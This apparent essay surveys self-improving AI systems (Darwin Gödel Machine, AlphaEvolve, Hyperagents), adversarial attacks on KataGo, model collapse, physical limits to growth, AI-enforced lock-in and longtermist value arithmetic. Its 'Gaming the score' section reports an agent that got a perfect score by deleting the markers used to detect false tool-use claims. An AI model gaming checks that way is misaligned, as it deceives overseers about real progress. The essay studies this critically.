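The usual remedy for cycles is to train each new player against a varied pool of earlier ones. When Czarnecki and colleagues simulated this, players trained with small pools kept cycling, but those trained with pools above a critical size reached the best strategies in almost all the real games. In the disc game, no pool was large enough to stop the cycling. Czarnecki and colleagues also prove that a player that beats the whole pool must be an improvement if the pool covers every important style at some level of skill. But in a large game, nobody can list those styles in advance.

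Balduzzi and colleagues found that training players against the opponents they already beat can help. Training rock to do better against paper instead makes it more like scissors, so the pool loses variety. In Blotto and a related game, their method produced stronger pools than the alternatives, and ordinary self-play did worst.

Even a large pool of opponents may lack one that exposes a program's weakness. *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs* (2022) describes programs trained specifically to beat KataGo, a Go program stronger than any human. The most successful attack exploits KataGo's poor judgement of stones that form a ring. One of the researchers learned this attack and used it to beat several superhuman programs without a computer's help. An amateur could beat one of the team's attack programs, even though that program could beat KataGo and KataGo could easily beat the amateur.

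KataGo's developers responded by adding such positions to its training, but *Can Go AIs be adversarially robust?* (2024) reports that a new version of the attack still won 65% of games against the December 2023 program. The developers trained on that attack too, and yet another version won 56% of games against the May 2024 program, even when KataGo searched much longer before each move. The training made KataGo harder to beat but did not remove the weakness. Playing an enormous number of games against itself had improved KataGo's play without exposing a flaw that a person could exploit.

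### Programs that evolve programs

*Digital Red Queen* (Kumar, Bahlous-Boldi and colleagues, 2026) uses a language model to evolve programs for Core War, a game in which programs share a computer's memory and try to crash one another. The model proposes changes to the programs, and simulated battles select the winners. Each round evolves a new program to defeat the winners of all previous rounds. Using up to ten past winners as opponents, instead of only the latest, reduced the number of three-way cycles by 77%.

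Programs trained against a single human-written opponent beat or tied with only 28% of human-written programs on average. Average performance rose over the rounds, and one strong program reached 85%. But the programs' behaviour changed less and less. Kumar and colleagues partly expected this, because each new opponent makes up a smaller share of a growing pool.

Google DeepMind's AlphaEvolve searches for better algorithms (*AlphaEvolve*, 2025). A language model alters the better programs found so far, and a scoring program, usually written by the user, selects among the results (*Mathematical exploration and discovery at scale*, 2025). AlphaEvolve's best-known discovery is a way to multiply two 4×4 matrices of complex numbers with 48 multiplications, one fewer than the previous record. Nobody knows whether 47 is possible, so a run that stops at 48 may have found the best answer or got stuck.

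Success also depends on the person who writes the scoring program. According to *Intentmaking and Sensemaking* (2026), experts spent many months working out the constraints and rewards that would lead AlphaEvolve to valid solutions. The language model may matter less, since *CodeEvolve* (2025) reports that its open-source system matched or beat AlphaEvolve's published results on five of nine benchmarks.

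### Programs that rewrite themselves

In 2003 the computer scientist Jürgen Schmidhuber proposed the *Gödel machine*, which would rewrite its own code whenever it could prove that the change was an improvement. Such proofs are almost never possible in practice, so *Darwin Gödel Machine* (Zhang, Hu and colleagues, 2025) replaces proof with testing. Its system starts with one coding agent, which consists of a language model and a *scaffold*, the code that gives the model its tools and instructions. The agent creates new agents by editing the scaffold, while the language model stays fixed. The system scores the new agents on coding benchmarks, archives every agent that can still edit code, and usually picks high scorers to modify next.

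After 80 rounds, the best agent solved 50% of a sample of SWE-bench problems, up from 20%. In a separate run, the score on the full Polyglot benchmark rose from 14.2% to 30.7%. The best score in the archive could never fall, because the archive kept the agent that achieved it. But performance dropped twice along the line of descent that led to the best SWE-bench agent, and a system that accepted only immediate improvements would have abandoned that line. Without an archive, one bad change made later improvements harder. Gains also soon tapered off when the agents could not improve the part that did the rewriting.

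*Recursive Self-Improvement in AI* (2026), a survey, reports the criticism that self-improving systems still rely on an improvement procedure that people fixed in advance. The Darwin Gödel Machine, for example, uses handwritten instructions to decide what to change next. In *Hyperagents*, Zhang, Zhao and colleagues (2026) let the agents rewrite that procedure too. They then applied procedures that had evolved on two tasks, reviewing papers and training simulated robots, to a new task, grading solutions to mathematical problems. In 50 rounds, the original procedure typically produced no improvement, while the evolved procedures produced large gains. The system had therefore learned something general about how to improve agents.

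The raw scores are less impressive than they look. In paper review, the agents' accuracy at predicting which papers a conference had accepted rose from 0% to 71%, but the initial agent scored zero because it did not answer in the required format. Guessing would be right half the time if acceptances and rejections were equally common. A human-designed reviewer program scored 63%.

| System | What varies | What selects | Start | Finish | Still improving? |
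|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Digital Red Queen | Core War programs | Battles with earlier winners | 28% of human programs beaten or tied after one round | 85%, for one strong program | Yes, on average, but behaviour changed more slowly |
| AlphaEvolve | Algorithms | The user's scoring program | 49 multiplications (previous record) | 48 | Unknown |
| Darwin Gödel Machine | An agent's scaffold | Coding benchmarks | 14.2% on Polyglot | 30.7% | Open question |
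| Hyperagents | The scaffold and the improvement procedure | Benchmarks in several fields | 8.4% on Polyglot | 26.7% | Open question |

*Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) claims that self-modifying agents can improve continuously, without fixed boundaries. None of these experiments establishes that they can. *Hyperagents* describes unbounded or self-accelerating improvement as a long-term motivation, not a result.

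There is also a theoretical reason to doubt that these systems keep improving. *Audit the Scaffold, Not the Checkpoint* (2026) points out that a fixed language model has some best score that it could reach with any scaffold. Rewriting the scaffold can bring the system closer to that score but never past it, and a team of agents that use the same fixed model can't exceed it either. We can't tell from this argument how high that score is. When Zhang and colleagues gave the best agent from the Darwin Gödel Machine a newer model, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, it solved 59.5% of the SWE-bench sample, while the original scaffold with the same model solved 19%. So scaffolds can make a large difference, but eventually further progress needs a better model. A system that trained its own successor could raise the best possible score, but it would need far more chips and experiments, and this need limits AI research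 generally.

### What researchers mean by open-endedness

Many of these projects aim for *open-endedness*. The idea comes from artificial life, a field that *Hyper Algorithm Design Agent* (2026) describes as trying to reproduce the endless novelty of biological evolution in a computer. In 2024, Edward Hughes and co-authors proposed a more precise definition, under which a system is open-ended to an observer if it keeps producing things that are both novel and learnable. The observer can't fully predict what comes next, but studying the earlier products makes the later ones easier to predict. Random static fails this test because there is nothing to learn from it.

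The definition of open-endedness does not require improvement. Suppose a program invents a new musical style every year, and listeners find each one surprising at first but gradually learn how the styles develop. The program is open-ended even if nobody enjoys the hundredth style more than the first. A chess program that improved a little every year only by searching further ahead might make steady progress without producing anything new. Open-endedness also depends on the observer. If a system's proofs became too difficult for people to learn anything from, the system would no longer be open-ended to them, although it might be to another machine.

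Open-endedness may still help a system improve. For example, the Darwin Gödel Machine kept mediocre agents in its archive whose descendants were excellent. Novelty supplies the variation that selection needs, but the system also needs a separate way to identify which new variants are improvements.

### Gaming the score

If a score is only a proxy for what people want, a system can raise the score without doing what they want. Kumar and colleagues had to modify their Core War simulator because the language model's programs exploited flaws in it, for instance by generating extremely large numbers. In a side experiment with the Darwin Gödel Machine, the task was to stop agents from falsely claiming to have used a tool. One agent got a perfect score by removing the markers the researchers used to detect false claims.

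Longer searches make this problem worse. Suppose one in a thousand changes exploits a flaw in the test. A run of 80 changes has about an 8% chance of finding such an exploit, but a run of 3,000 has about a 95% chance. An exploit that raises the score more than real improvements do will then spread, and the score will keep rising after real progress has stopped.

Researchers can test the final system on problems that played no part in selection. The Darwin Gödel Machine passed such a test when the agent that had evolved on SWE-bench scored 28.9% on Polyglot, compared with 14.2% for the original agent. This is good evidence of a real gain in coding, but such a test would not reveal a flaw that both benchmarks share.

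### Training on a model's own output

A system can also get worse by training on its own errors. In 2024 Ilia Shumailov and co-authors trained a language model on text that an earlier version had written, then repeated the process with the new model's text. After several generations, the model responded to a prompt about medieval architecture with a list of jackrabbits with tails of different colours. The researchers called this decline *model collapse*.

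Suppose a model estimates the average and variance of 100 measurements and generates 100 new ones, and each later model does the same with the previous model's output. Rare values often don't appear in the sample, so later models are not trained on them. On average, the variance shrinks by 1% per generation, the same rate at which a population of 50 breeding animals loses genetic variation.

Whether collapse happens depends on what researchers do with the original data. Shumailov and co-authors found much less damage when they kept 10% of the original data in each generation. Later in 2024, Matthias Gerstgrasser and co-authors showed that researchers can avoid collapse by adding synthetic data to the real data instead of replacing the real data. In their simplest mathematical model, the error is 100 times as large after 100 generations if the data are replaced, but never exceeds about 1.6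 times its original level if they accumulate.

However, a model can avoid collapse without improving. Elvis Dohmatob and co-authors found that if even a small, constant share of the training data is synthetic and of lower quality, enlarging the dataset may eventually stop helping. Real data can keep a model from drifting away from the truth, but the model's own unchecked output adds no new information about the world.

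A reliable check can add that information. Suppose a model answers 30% of a set of problems correctly. If it trains on all its answers, 70% of its training examples are wrong. If a checker passes every correct answer and only 1% of the wrong ones, about 98% of the remaining examples are right. If the checker instead passes half of the wrong answers, only 46% are right. The chess and Go program AlphaZero learned entirely from games against itself without collapsing, because the rules of the game determined who had won.

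### Where an outside test exists

All these systems depend on a test of success that they cannot redefine, and such tests are most reliable in mathematics, programming and games. A computer can check every step of a formal proof, but not whether the theorem is worth proving. It can also run a program and measure its speed, but a set of tests covers only the cases someone thought to include. The rules of Go determine who won each game, but as KataGo's record shows, winning doesn't guarantee that a system would beat an opponent it has never played.

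In the natural sciences, experiments are a good outside test, but many are slow and expensive. A system that proposes a thousand drugs a day still has to wait for clinical trials. Researchers often substitute human judgement where no such test exists, as they did in the paper-review task. But a system scored on agreement with past reviewers is rewarded for reproducing their mistakes as well as their insights, and a system trained to win approval may learn to persuade people instead of being right.

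The test is weakest for questions about how a whole society should develop. Nobody can rerun a century under two constitutions to see which gave people better lives, and by the time the results of a bad choice are clear, it may be too late to choose a better one. Self-improving AI could therefore become far better at proofs and software without becoming equally good at deciding what to use them for.

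## Limits, permanent settlements and the value of the whole path

Even an AI system with a reliable test for every skill would need energy and matter, and the supply of both is finite, so growth has to stop eventually. This is a serious problem for an argument that requires endless progress, but many arguments about advanced AI require only that progress reach a very high level before it stops.

### How long growth can last

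An economy that grows by 2% a year doubles about every 35 years. In *This Can't Go On*, Holden Karnofsky calculates that after 8,200 years it would be about 3 × 10^70 times its present size. Our galaxy probably contains fewer than 10^70 atoms, and no one could travel beyond it in that time, so each atom would have to support several economies as large as today's. People have already been farming for longer than 8,200 years, so if human history is long, growth at this rate can last for only a small part of it. Karnofsky expects it to give way to stagnation, collapse, or much faster growth that soon reaches a limit.

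A stock of fuel also runs out much sooner if its use keeps growing. Let *C* be this year's use, *R* the stock and *g* the yearly growth rate. Yearly use after *t* years is *C* × e^(*gt*), and total use up to year *T* is (*C*/*g*) × (e^(*gT*) − 1). Setting this equal to *R* and solving for *T* gives

*T* = (1/*g*) × ln(1 + *gR*/*C*).

| Yearly growth in use | Stock of 1 million years at present use | Stock of 1 billion years at present use |
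|---|---|---|
| 0% | 1 million years | 1 billion years |
| 1% | 921 years | 1,612 years |
| 3% | 344 years | 574 years |
| 15% | 79 years | 126 years |

If fuel use grows 3% a year, a stock a thousand times larger lasts only 230 years longer. How long the fuel lasts therefore depends heavily on the growth rate and only slightly on errors in estimates of the world's fuel.

In *AI Hastens Limits to Exponential Growth*, Nachtrieb and Smith (2026) apply this reasoning to deuterium, a form of hydrogen in seawater that could fuel nuclear fusion. The oceans hold enough to supply the world's present energy use for about 25 billion years, far longer than the sun will last. If energy use grew 3% a year, the deuterium would run out in about 680 years. The next table uses their figures to show roughly how many years remain before each of five limits.

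| Limit | 1% growth | 3% growth | 15% growth |
|---|---|---|---|
| Energy use equals all the sunlight that reaches Earth | 910 | 300 | 60 |
| Waste heat makes Earth's surface hot enough to boil water | 1,000 | 330 | 67 |
| The oceans' deuterium runs out | 1,900 | 680 | 150 |
| Energy use equals the sun's whole output | 3,100 | 1,000 | 200 |
| Reaching new stars fast enough requires travel faster than light | 4,400 | 1,300 | 240 |

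The waste-heat limit applies however much fuel there is. Nearly all the energy people use ends up as heat, and Earth loses heat only by radiating it into space, which it does faster when it is hotter. Fusion would add to the heat the sun already supplies. The planet would become very unpleasant long before water boiled. If nothing else about the climate changed, fusion power equal to about 900 times today's energy use would warm Earth by some 10°C, and energy use growing 3% a year would reach that level in about 226 years.

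Moving into space postpones the end of exponential growth but cannot prevent it. A civilization that captures the light of every star within a distance *X* has energy proportional to *X*³, so to grow at a rate *g* it must expand its frontier at a speed of *gX*/3. At 3% annual growth, the required speed reaches the speed of light when the frontier is 100 light-years away.

The 15% column is much less realistic than the others because it applies the recent growth rate of electricity use by AI data centres to all the world's energy use. AI used about 1.5% of the world's electricity in 2024, so even at 15% growth it would take 28 years to use as much electricity as the whole world does today. Nachtrieb and Smith accept that rising energy prices, more efficient computers or a shortage of training data could slow AI's growth well before it reached a physical limit. Smith works for the rocket company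 Blue Origin, which could profit from their conclusion that people should collect solar power in space.

The slower columns do not depend on AI, and other calculations give similar results. Scientific American's *Growth Has an Expiration Date* estimates that growth of 2% a year would bring Earth's surface to boiling point in a little over 400 years. Do the Math, the blog behind that article, finds that growth of 2.3% a year would require the sun's whole output in about 1,350 years.

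These limits rule out endless growth by a constant percentage, but slower growth could last far longer. Ord, in *Shaping humanity's longterm trajectory*, suggests that a civilization spreading through space might grow with the cube of time, as the volume within its frontier does. Its growth rate would be about 0.3% a year after 1,000 years and 0.0003% a year after a million. Even this growth would eventually end, because the accelerating expansion of the universe puts most galaxies permanently out of reach.

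### Whether knowledge or value can grow without energy

The physicist David Deutsch argues in *The Beginning of Infinity* (2011) that knowledge can grow without limit. In his view, people can achieve anything the laws of physics permit if they find the right explanation, and each solution raises new problems worth solving.

But endless knowledge would not necessarily bring endless capability. Arithmetic has infinitely many theorems, but proving a trillion more would not let anyone get more energy out of sunlight than it contains. A finite region with finite energy can also hold only a finite amount of information, as the physicist Jacob Bekenstein argued in 1981. A civilization that stopped expanding would therefore eventually have to forget some things to learn others.

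Deutsch could reply that today's physics may be wrong, as earlier physics was. That is possible, and the limits in the table would change if people found a way to travel faster than light. But if future discoveries are unpredictable, we can't count on them to sustain growth of 2% a year.

A more practical reply is that output can become more valuable without using more energy. For example, a good novel needs no more paper than a bad one. But if energy use stayed constant while output grew by 2% a year, each unit of energy would have to produce about 400 million times as much value after 1,000 years. This is impossible for tasks such as lifting freight, which need a minimum amount of energy, so nearly all the growth would have to come from goods like novels, which can become more valuable without using more energy.

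Karnofsky, in *More on “multiple world-size economies per atom”*, pushes this reply as far as he can. He imagines that the best second of someone's life is worth as much as everything the world now produces in a year. He then imagines a year made up entirely of such seconds, with one person living that year for every atom in the galaxy. At 2% annual growth, the economy would pass this total in 9,150 years. For that growth to continue another 1,200 years, each of those people would need a year about 20 billion times better.

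Karnofsky accepts that this does not prove such growth impossible. He argues that nobody has a good reason to expect it, since the trend is only a couple of centuries old. He also assumes that 2% growth means 2% more of whatever is really valuable. Measured output might keep rising for longer if it stopped tracking anything people care about, but its growth would then not be evidence about welfare.

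### Technological maturity as an end state

*Technological maturity* is the state in which a civilization has nearly all the capabilities that physics allows. If Bostrom's completion conjecture is true, any civilization that keeps doing research long enough will get there, and AI that speeds up research would get it there sooner. Karnofsky expects explosive growth to end this way. An economy that doubled every year would reach the limit set by the number of atoms in the galaxy within about 250 years, and one that doubled every month would reach it in about 20.

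People who expect an intelligence explosion are therefore usually predicting a very high plateau. The faster AI drives progress, the sooner progress ends. The physical limits described so far are all far above today's level, so they leave room for such a plateau.

A plateau close to today's level is less plausible. Bostrom points out that it would mean we reached our final condition at a time of exceptionally rapid change. He calculated in 2007 that if the economy kept growing as it had over the previous half-century, the world would be about seven times richer by 2050 and almost 50 times richer by 2100. For a plateau near today's level, that growth would have to stop soon and never resume.

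Maturity is a plateau in capability only. A mature civilization could still increase its output by settling more of space, and its members could be happy or miserable. A civilization might mistake a stall for maturity because nobody may know whether a better method exists, as with AlphaEvolve's matrix multiplication record.

### How AI could make an arrangement last

New technology has repeatedly upset societies that seemed settled, and technological maturity would remove this source of change. MacAskill argues in Forethought's *Persistent Path-Dependence* (2025) that other sources may disappear as well. He compares history to a roulette wheel, where the ball's path is unpredictable but always ends in a single slot.

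He takes his definition of lock-in from *AGI and Lock-in* (2022) by Lukas Finnveden, Jess Riedel and Carl Shulman. A feature of the world becomes locked in at a certain time if its long-run outcome was unpredictable before then, but far fewer outcomes remain likely afterwards. A locked-in feature can keep changing. For example, a civilization that could never escape a cycle of boom and bust would be locked in.

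MacAskill summarizes their account of how AI could preserve a constitution indefinitely. In this scenario, a government that dominates the world trains an AI system to understand the constitution and gives the system the goal of enforcing it. The government puts the system in charge of the police and army, or builds police and army robots that obey the constitution and consult the system when its meaning is unclear. It stores copies of the system in many places. As the working copies learn and change, the government reloads the original to check that they still have the same goal. Reloading the original would be like bringing back James Madison and Alexander Hamilton to settle disputes over the American constitution.

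Rulers could also preserve their own values. If Stalin could have copied his mind in the 1950s, he could have lived indefinitely and filled the government, police and army with copies of himself. Future rulers might design citizens who sincerely approve of them, and so have no need to spy on anyone. Even without a dictator, people could make their own beliefs permanent to show loyalty to a religion or party, or design children who share the moral views of the day. MacAskill worries that this would end moral progress if it depends on new generations seeing things differently.

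Bostrom uses the term *singleton* for a single decision-making authority at the highest level, with no rival able to challenge it. It could be a dictator, a democratic world government or an AI system. A singleton would end the competition between states that has forced them to adopt new technology. Unlike Tokugawa Japan, it would have no foreign warships to fear, so it could permanently stop research at any level it chose. It could also deliberately advance to technological maturity, and it could forbid competition that makes everyone worse off.

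Lock-in does not strictly require a singleton. MacAskill suggests that two rival powers could sign a treaty and build all their military AI systems to enforce it, provided each could inspect the other's systems. If defence became much easier than attack, several countries could each preserve their own institutions.

A ruler also doesn't need to secure power forever at the first attempt. In *Bootstrapping to Viatopia*, MacAskill uses the term *lock-in escape velocity* to describe how a short period of secure power can lead to a longer one. Suppose a world government has a 10% chance of losing power in its first decade, but uses each decade to halve the risk in the next. Its chance of never losing power is about 81%. If the risk stayed at 10% per decade, its chance of lasting 1,000 years would be less than 1 in 30,000.

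### Error, drift and revolt

No past institution comes close to this kind of permanence. If a typical state has a 0.5% chance of ending each year, a state would need an annual risk about 7,000 times lower to have an even chance of lasting a million years. MacAskill replies that earlier rulers died, could not choose their successors' values and could not build institutions that reliably followed their wishes. This is a good reason not to assume that future institutions will be as unstable as past ones, but the proposed replacements for those rulers and institutions could fail in other ways.

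Accidental damage is probably the easiest problem to solve. Suppose a government keeps ten copies of its AI system, each with a 1% chance of being destroyed in a given year, and replaces any lost copies every year. If the risks are independent, the chance of losing all ten in the same year is 1 in 10^20. But if a shared flaw or a war has a one-in-a-million chance each year of destroying every copy, the chance of losing them all at some point within a million years is about 63%.

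Perfect copying also preserves mistakes. If the founders describe their goal badly, the system will enforce the bad description as faithfully as it would a good one. Reloading the original does not entirely solve this, because situations will arise that its designers never considered. Madison would need to learn a lot about computers before judging a case about the rights of digital minds, and he might change his opinions while learning.

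Values could drift apart for similar reasons, especially across space. A colony 100 light-years away would wait 200 years for an answer from Earth, so it would need its own copy of the enforcing system. That copy might gradually come to interpret the constitution differently. Checking it against an original could limit this, but only if the colony kept doing so.

Rulers who no longer needed human soldiers, workers or taxpayers would have less to fear from a revolt, but they would depend on their AI systems continuing to follow their orders. People who wanted to overthrow the constitution would have thousands of years to look for inputs that made those systems misbehave. A system that enforced a constitution would need to be far harder to exploit than the Go program KataGo, and nobody has shown how to build one.

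These objections make perfect permanence doubtful, but they are weaker against the claim that early choices could have very long-lasting effects. MacAskill is not confident that lock-in will happen. He expects uncertainty about the future's value, measured by variance, to shrink by about a third this century, mostly for reasons other than human extinction or AI takeover. This is a personal judgement that no historical record can test.

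### Adding up value over time

If civilization can end up on a plateau for a very long time, how smoothly it gets there may matter much less than how good the plateau is. To compare the two, Ord plots the value of civilization at each moment, so the area under the curve is the total value of its future. For a classical utilitarian, the height of the curve is the amount of happiness minus suffering. Others could also count knowledge, art or the natural world.

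The method is one way to think about *trajectory change*, a lasting change in the path civilization takes. Nick Beckstead argued in his thesis, *On the Overwhelming Importance of Shaping the Far Future* (2013), that such changes matter more than anything else we can affect, because they could influence development over millions or billions of years. Beckstead and Bostrom both picture civilization as a point moving through a space whose dimensions include technology, cooperation and wisdom. Ord uses one dimension so that he can add up the results.

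Suppose value rises steadily from 0 to 10 over ten centuries and then stays at 10 until civilization ends in century 110. The rise contributes 50 and the plateau 1,000, for a total of 1,050. The table shows how much various changes would reduce the total, both in this case and if the plateau lasted ten times as long.

| Change | Loss with a plateau of 100 centuries | Loss with a plateau of 1,000 centuries |
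|---|---|---|
| Five-century delay at the start, same end date | 50 | 50 |
| Five-century delay at the start, end moves back too | 0 | 0 |
| Collapse to 0 during the plateau, then a steady ten-century recovery | 50 | 50 |
| Ceiling of 8 instead of 10 | 202 | 2,002 |
| Extinction in century 20 | 900 | 9,900 |

If value rises at the same speed as before but levels off at the lower ceiling after eight centuries, the rise contributes 32 and the remaining 102 centuries contribute 816. The total is 848, which is 202 less than the original.

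A collapse that wipes out everything of value and takes a thousand years to repair reduces total value by about as much as lowering the ceiling by 5%. It would be terrible for the people who live through it, but on these assumptions it has little effect on the total. The comparison assumes full recovery. A collapse that led to extinction or to permanently worse institutions would belong in one of the last two rows.

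The cost of a delay does not grow with the length of the plateau, because the delay only replaces five good centuries at the end with five poor ones at the start. A lower ceiling reduces the value of every century on the plateau. Ord similarly finds that bringing all progress forward by a fixed time adds roughly

(final value − present value) × time gained,

if the end date stays the same. In the example, a one-year advance adds about 0.1 however long the plateau lasts. Making every moment 1% better adds 10.5 with the shorter plateau and about 100 with the longer one.

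But it is difficult to make every future moment better. Someone who makes a discovery usually brings it forward by a few years, because somebody else would have made it later. Ord thinks this was probably true even of farming. A change is a permanent improvement only if it would otherwise never have happened. Lock-in could make such changes possible, because if people improve values just before those values become fixed, the improvement might last.

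### When progress brings the end closer

In the example, a delay loses 50 or nothing, depending on what ends civilization. Forethought's *On the Value of Advancing Progress* (2024), also by Ord, explains why the cause matters. If the sun burns out or an asteroid hits, faster progress lets people spend more of the available time at a high level. If civilization ends because it invents a fatal weapon or uses up its resources, faster progress may also bring the end forward. In that case, people reach the good years sooner but get no more of them, and they lose some time at the present level. Ord compares this to skipping an early track on an album that keeps getting better.

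For example, a stock of fuel that would last a million years at the present rate of use would run out in 344 years if use grew by 3% a year, and in 79 years if it grew by 15%. The total amount of fuel is the same in both cases, so faster growth is better only if people use the energy more wisely, or if it helps them find another source before the stock runs out.

According to Ord, economists usually miss the problem because they assume that progress continues forever. On that assumption, people can always bring progress forward in time, and there will always be more to come. He finds this uncomfortably similar to a Ponzi scheme, which pays each investor with money from the next and works only if there is always a next one. The standard claim that faster progress makes the whole future better is an unusual case of an argument that does depend on open-ended progress. It holds only if the future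 is endless or ends at a date that progress does not affect.

Faster progress could still be valuable if it helped civilization avoid some danger. Ord notes that if each year brings a risk of catastrophe, a society that jumps ahead by a year might avoid a year's worth of that risk. Progress could also produce defences against asteroids or pandemics. But he thinks natural disasters pose little risk of extinction and that technology seems to have created larger dangers than it has removed.

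He is more sympathetic to *differential progress*, which means speeding up some kinds of progress relative to others. A society might try to improve its institutions or its defences against disease faster than its weapons. If it succeeded, it could change the height of the plateau and when it ends. This is a case for particular kinds of progress, and it may even require slowing others.

### Surviving and flourishing

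In *Better Futures*, MacAskill (2025) separates *surviving*, the chance of avoiding a future with almost no value, from *flourishing*, how good the future is if we survive. Suppose we have an 80% chance of surviving, but the future we can then expect is only 10% as valuable as the best feasible one. The overall expected value is 8% of the best. Guaranteeing survival would raise it by 2 percentage points, to 10%, while ensuring that survival always led to the best feasible future would raise it by 72 points, to 80%.

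The second gain is 36 times as large, but only because MacAskill thinks that most good futures would fall far short of the best. If survivors could already expect 90% of the best, guaranteeing survival would add 18 points and perfecting the future would add only 8. The calculation also assumes that each problem could be solved completely, which nobody can do. MacAskill thinks the best argument against his view is that progress on flourishing is difficult, and he concludes only that the two goals deserve roughly similar priority.

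He prefers *viatopia* to choosing an ideal society now and locking it in. Viatopia is a condition in which the risk of disaster is very low, many moral views can coexist, and society can still reach one of the best futures. His preference seems wise, since people in almost any past century would have locked in something we now find appalling. But keeping options open also requires some permanence, because a society has to prevent anyone from closing them.

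He also gives a reason why preventing human extinction might be worth less than it seems. If people died out but other mammals survived, he thinks another species would more likely than not build a civilization eventually. Even if none did, he puts the chance that aliens would settle our part of the universe at about 50%. Preventing human extinction would then mostly affect who lives here. If those other civilizations were as good as ours, the long-run value of preventing our extinction might be about 75% lower than people usually assume.

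### Doubts about enormous totals

These results depend on giving equal weight to benefits at every date, but economists often give later benefits less weight. If we reduced that weight by 1% a year in the original example, the five-century delay would reduce the total by more than 99%, while the lower ceiling would reduce it by about 0.03%. Ord rejects such discounting because he thinks a person's welfare matters equally whenever that person lives. He accepts that people may never receive a distant benefit, but he would include that risk explicitly as a probability.

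Thorstad argues that such risks greatly reduce the totals. In *High Risk, Low Reward* (2023), he shows that high risk can make preventing a catastrophe now less valuable, because another one will probably happen soon. Suppose each century that civilization survives is worth 1 unit, and the chance of extinction is 20% in every century. The expected total is 4 units. Removing all the danger from this century raises it to 5, a gain of 1. If the chance is 1% in every century, removing this century's danger raises the total from 99 to 100, also a gain of 1.

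The gain is much larger if the danger is temporary. If the chance of extinction is 20% this century and 0.1% in every later one, removing this century's danger raises the expected total from 800 units to 1,000. Anyone who claims that surviving this century is enormously valuable therefore has to explain why later centuries would be so much safer. A careful singleton or colonies in distant star systems might make them safer, but Thorstad finds the usual reasons for expecting such a fall in risk unconvincing.

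Effects can also fade while civilization survives. If an improvement is worth 1 unit in its first year and loses 1% of its remaining value each year, it is worth about 100 units in total, whether civilization lasts for 10,000 years or a billion. For the total to be very large, something must stop the fading, which is why MacAskill emphasizes lock-in so heavily.

The order of good and bad periods also makes no difference in Ord's method. A civilization that declines steadily from 10 to 0 has the same total as one that rises from 0 to 10 in the same time. The philosopher David Velleman argued in 1991 that an improving life can be preferable to a declining one with the same total welfare. Someone who thinks the same about civilizations could value steady progress for its own sake. On Ord's method, a history with three collapses and full recoveries (worth 900 in the original example) is better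 than a smooth rise to a permanent ceiling of 8 (worth 848).
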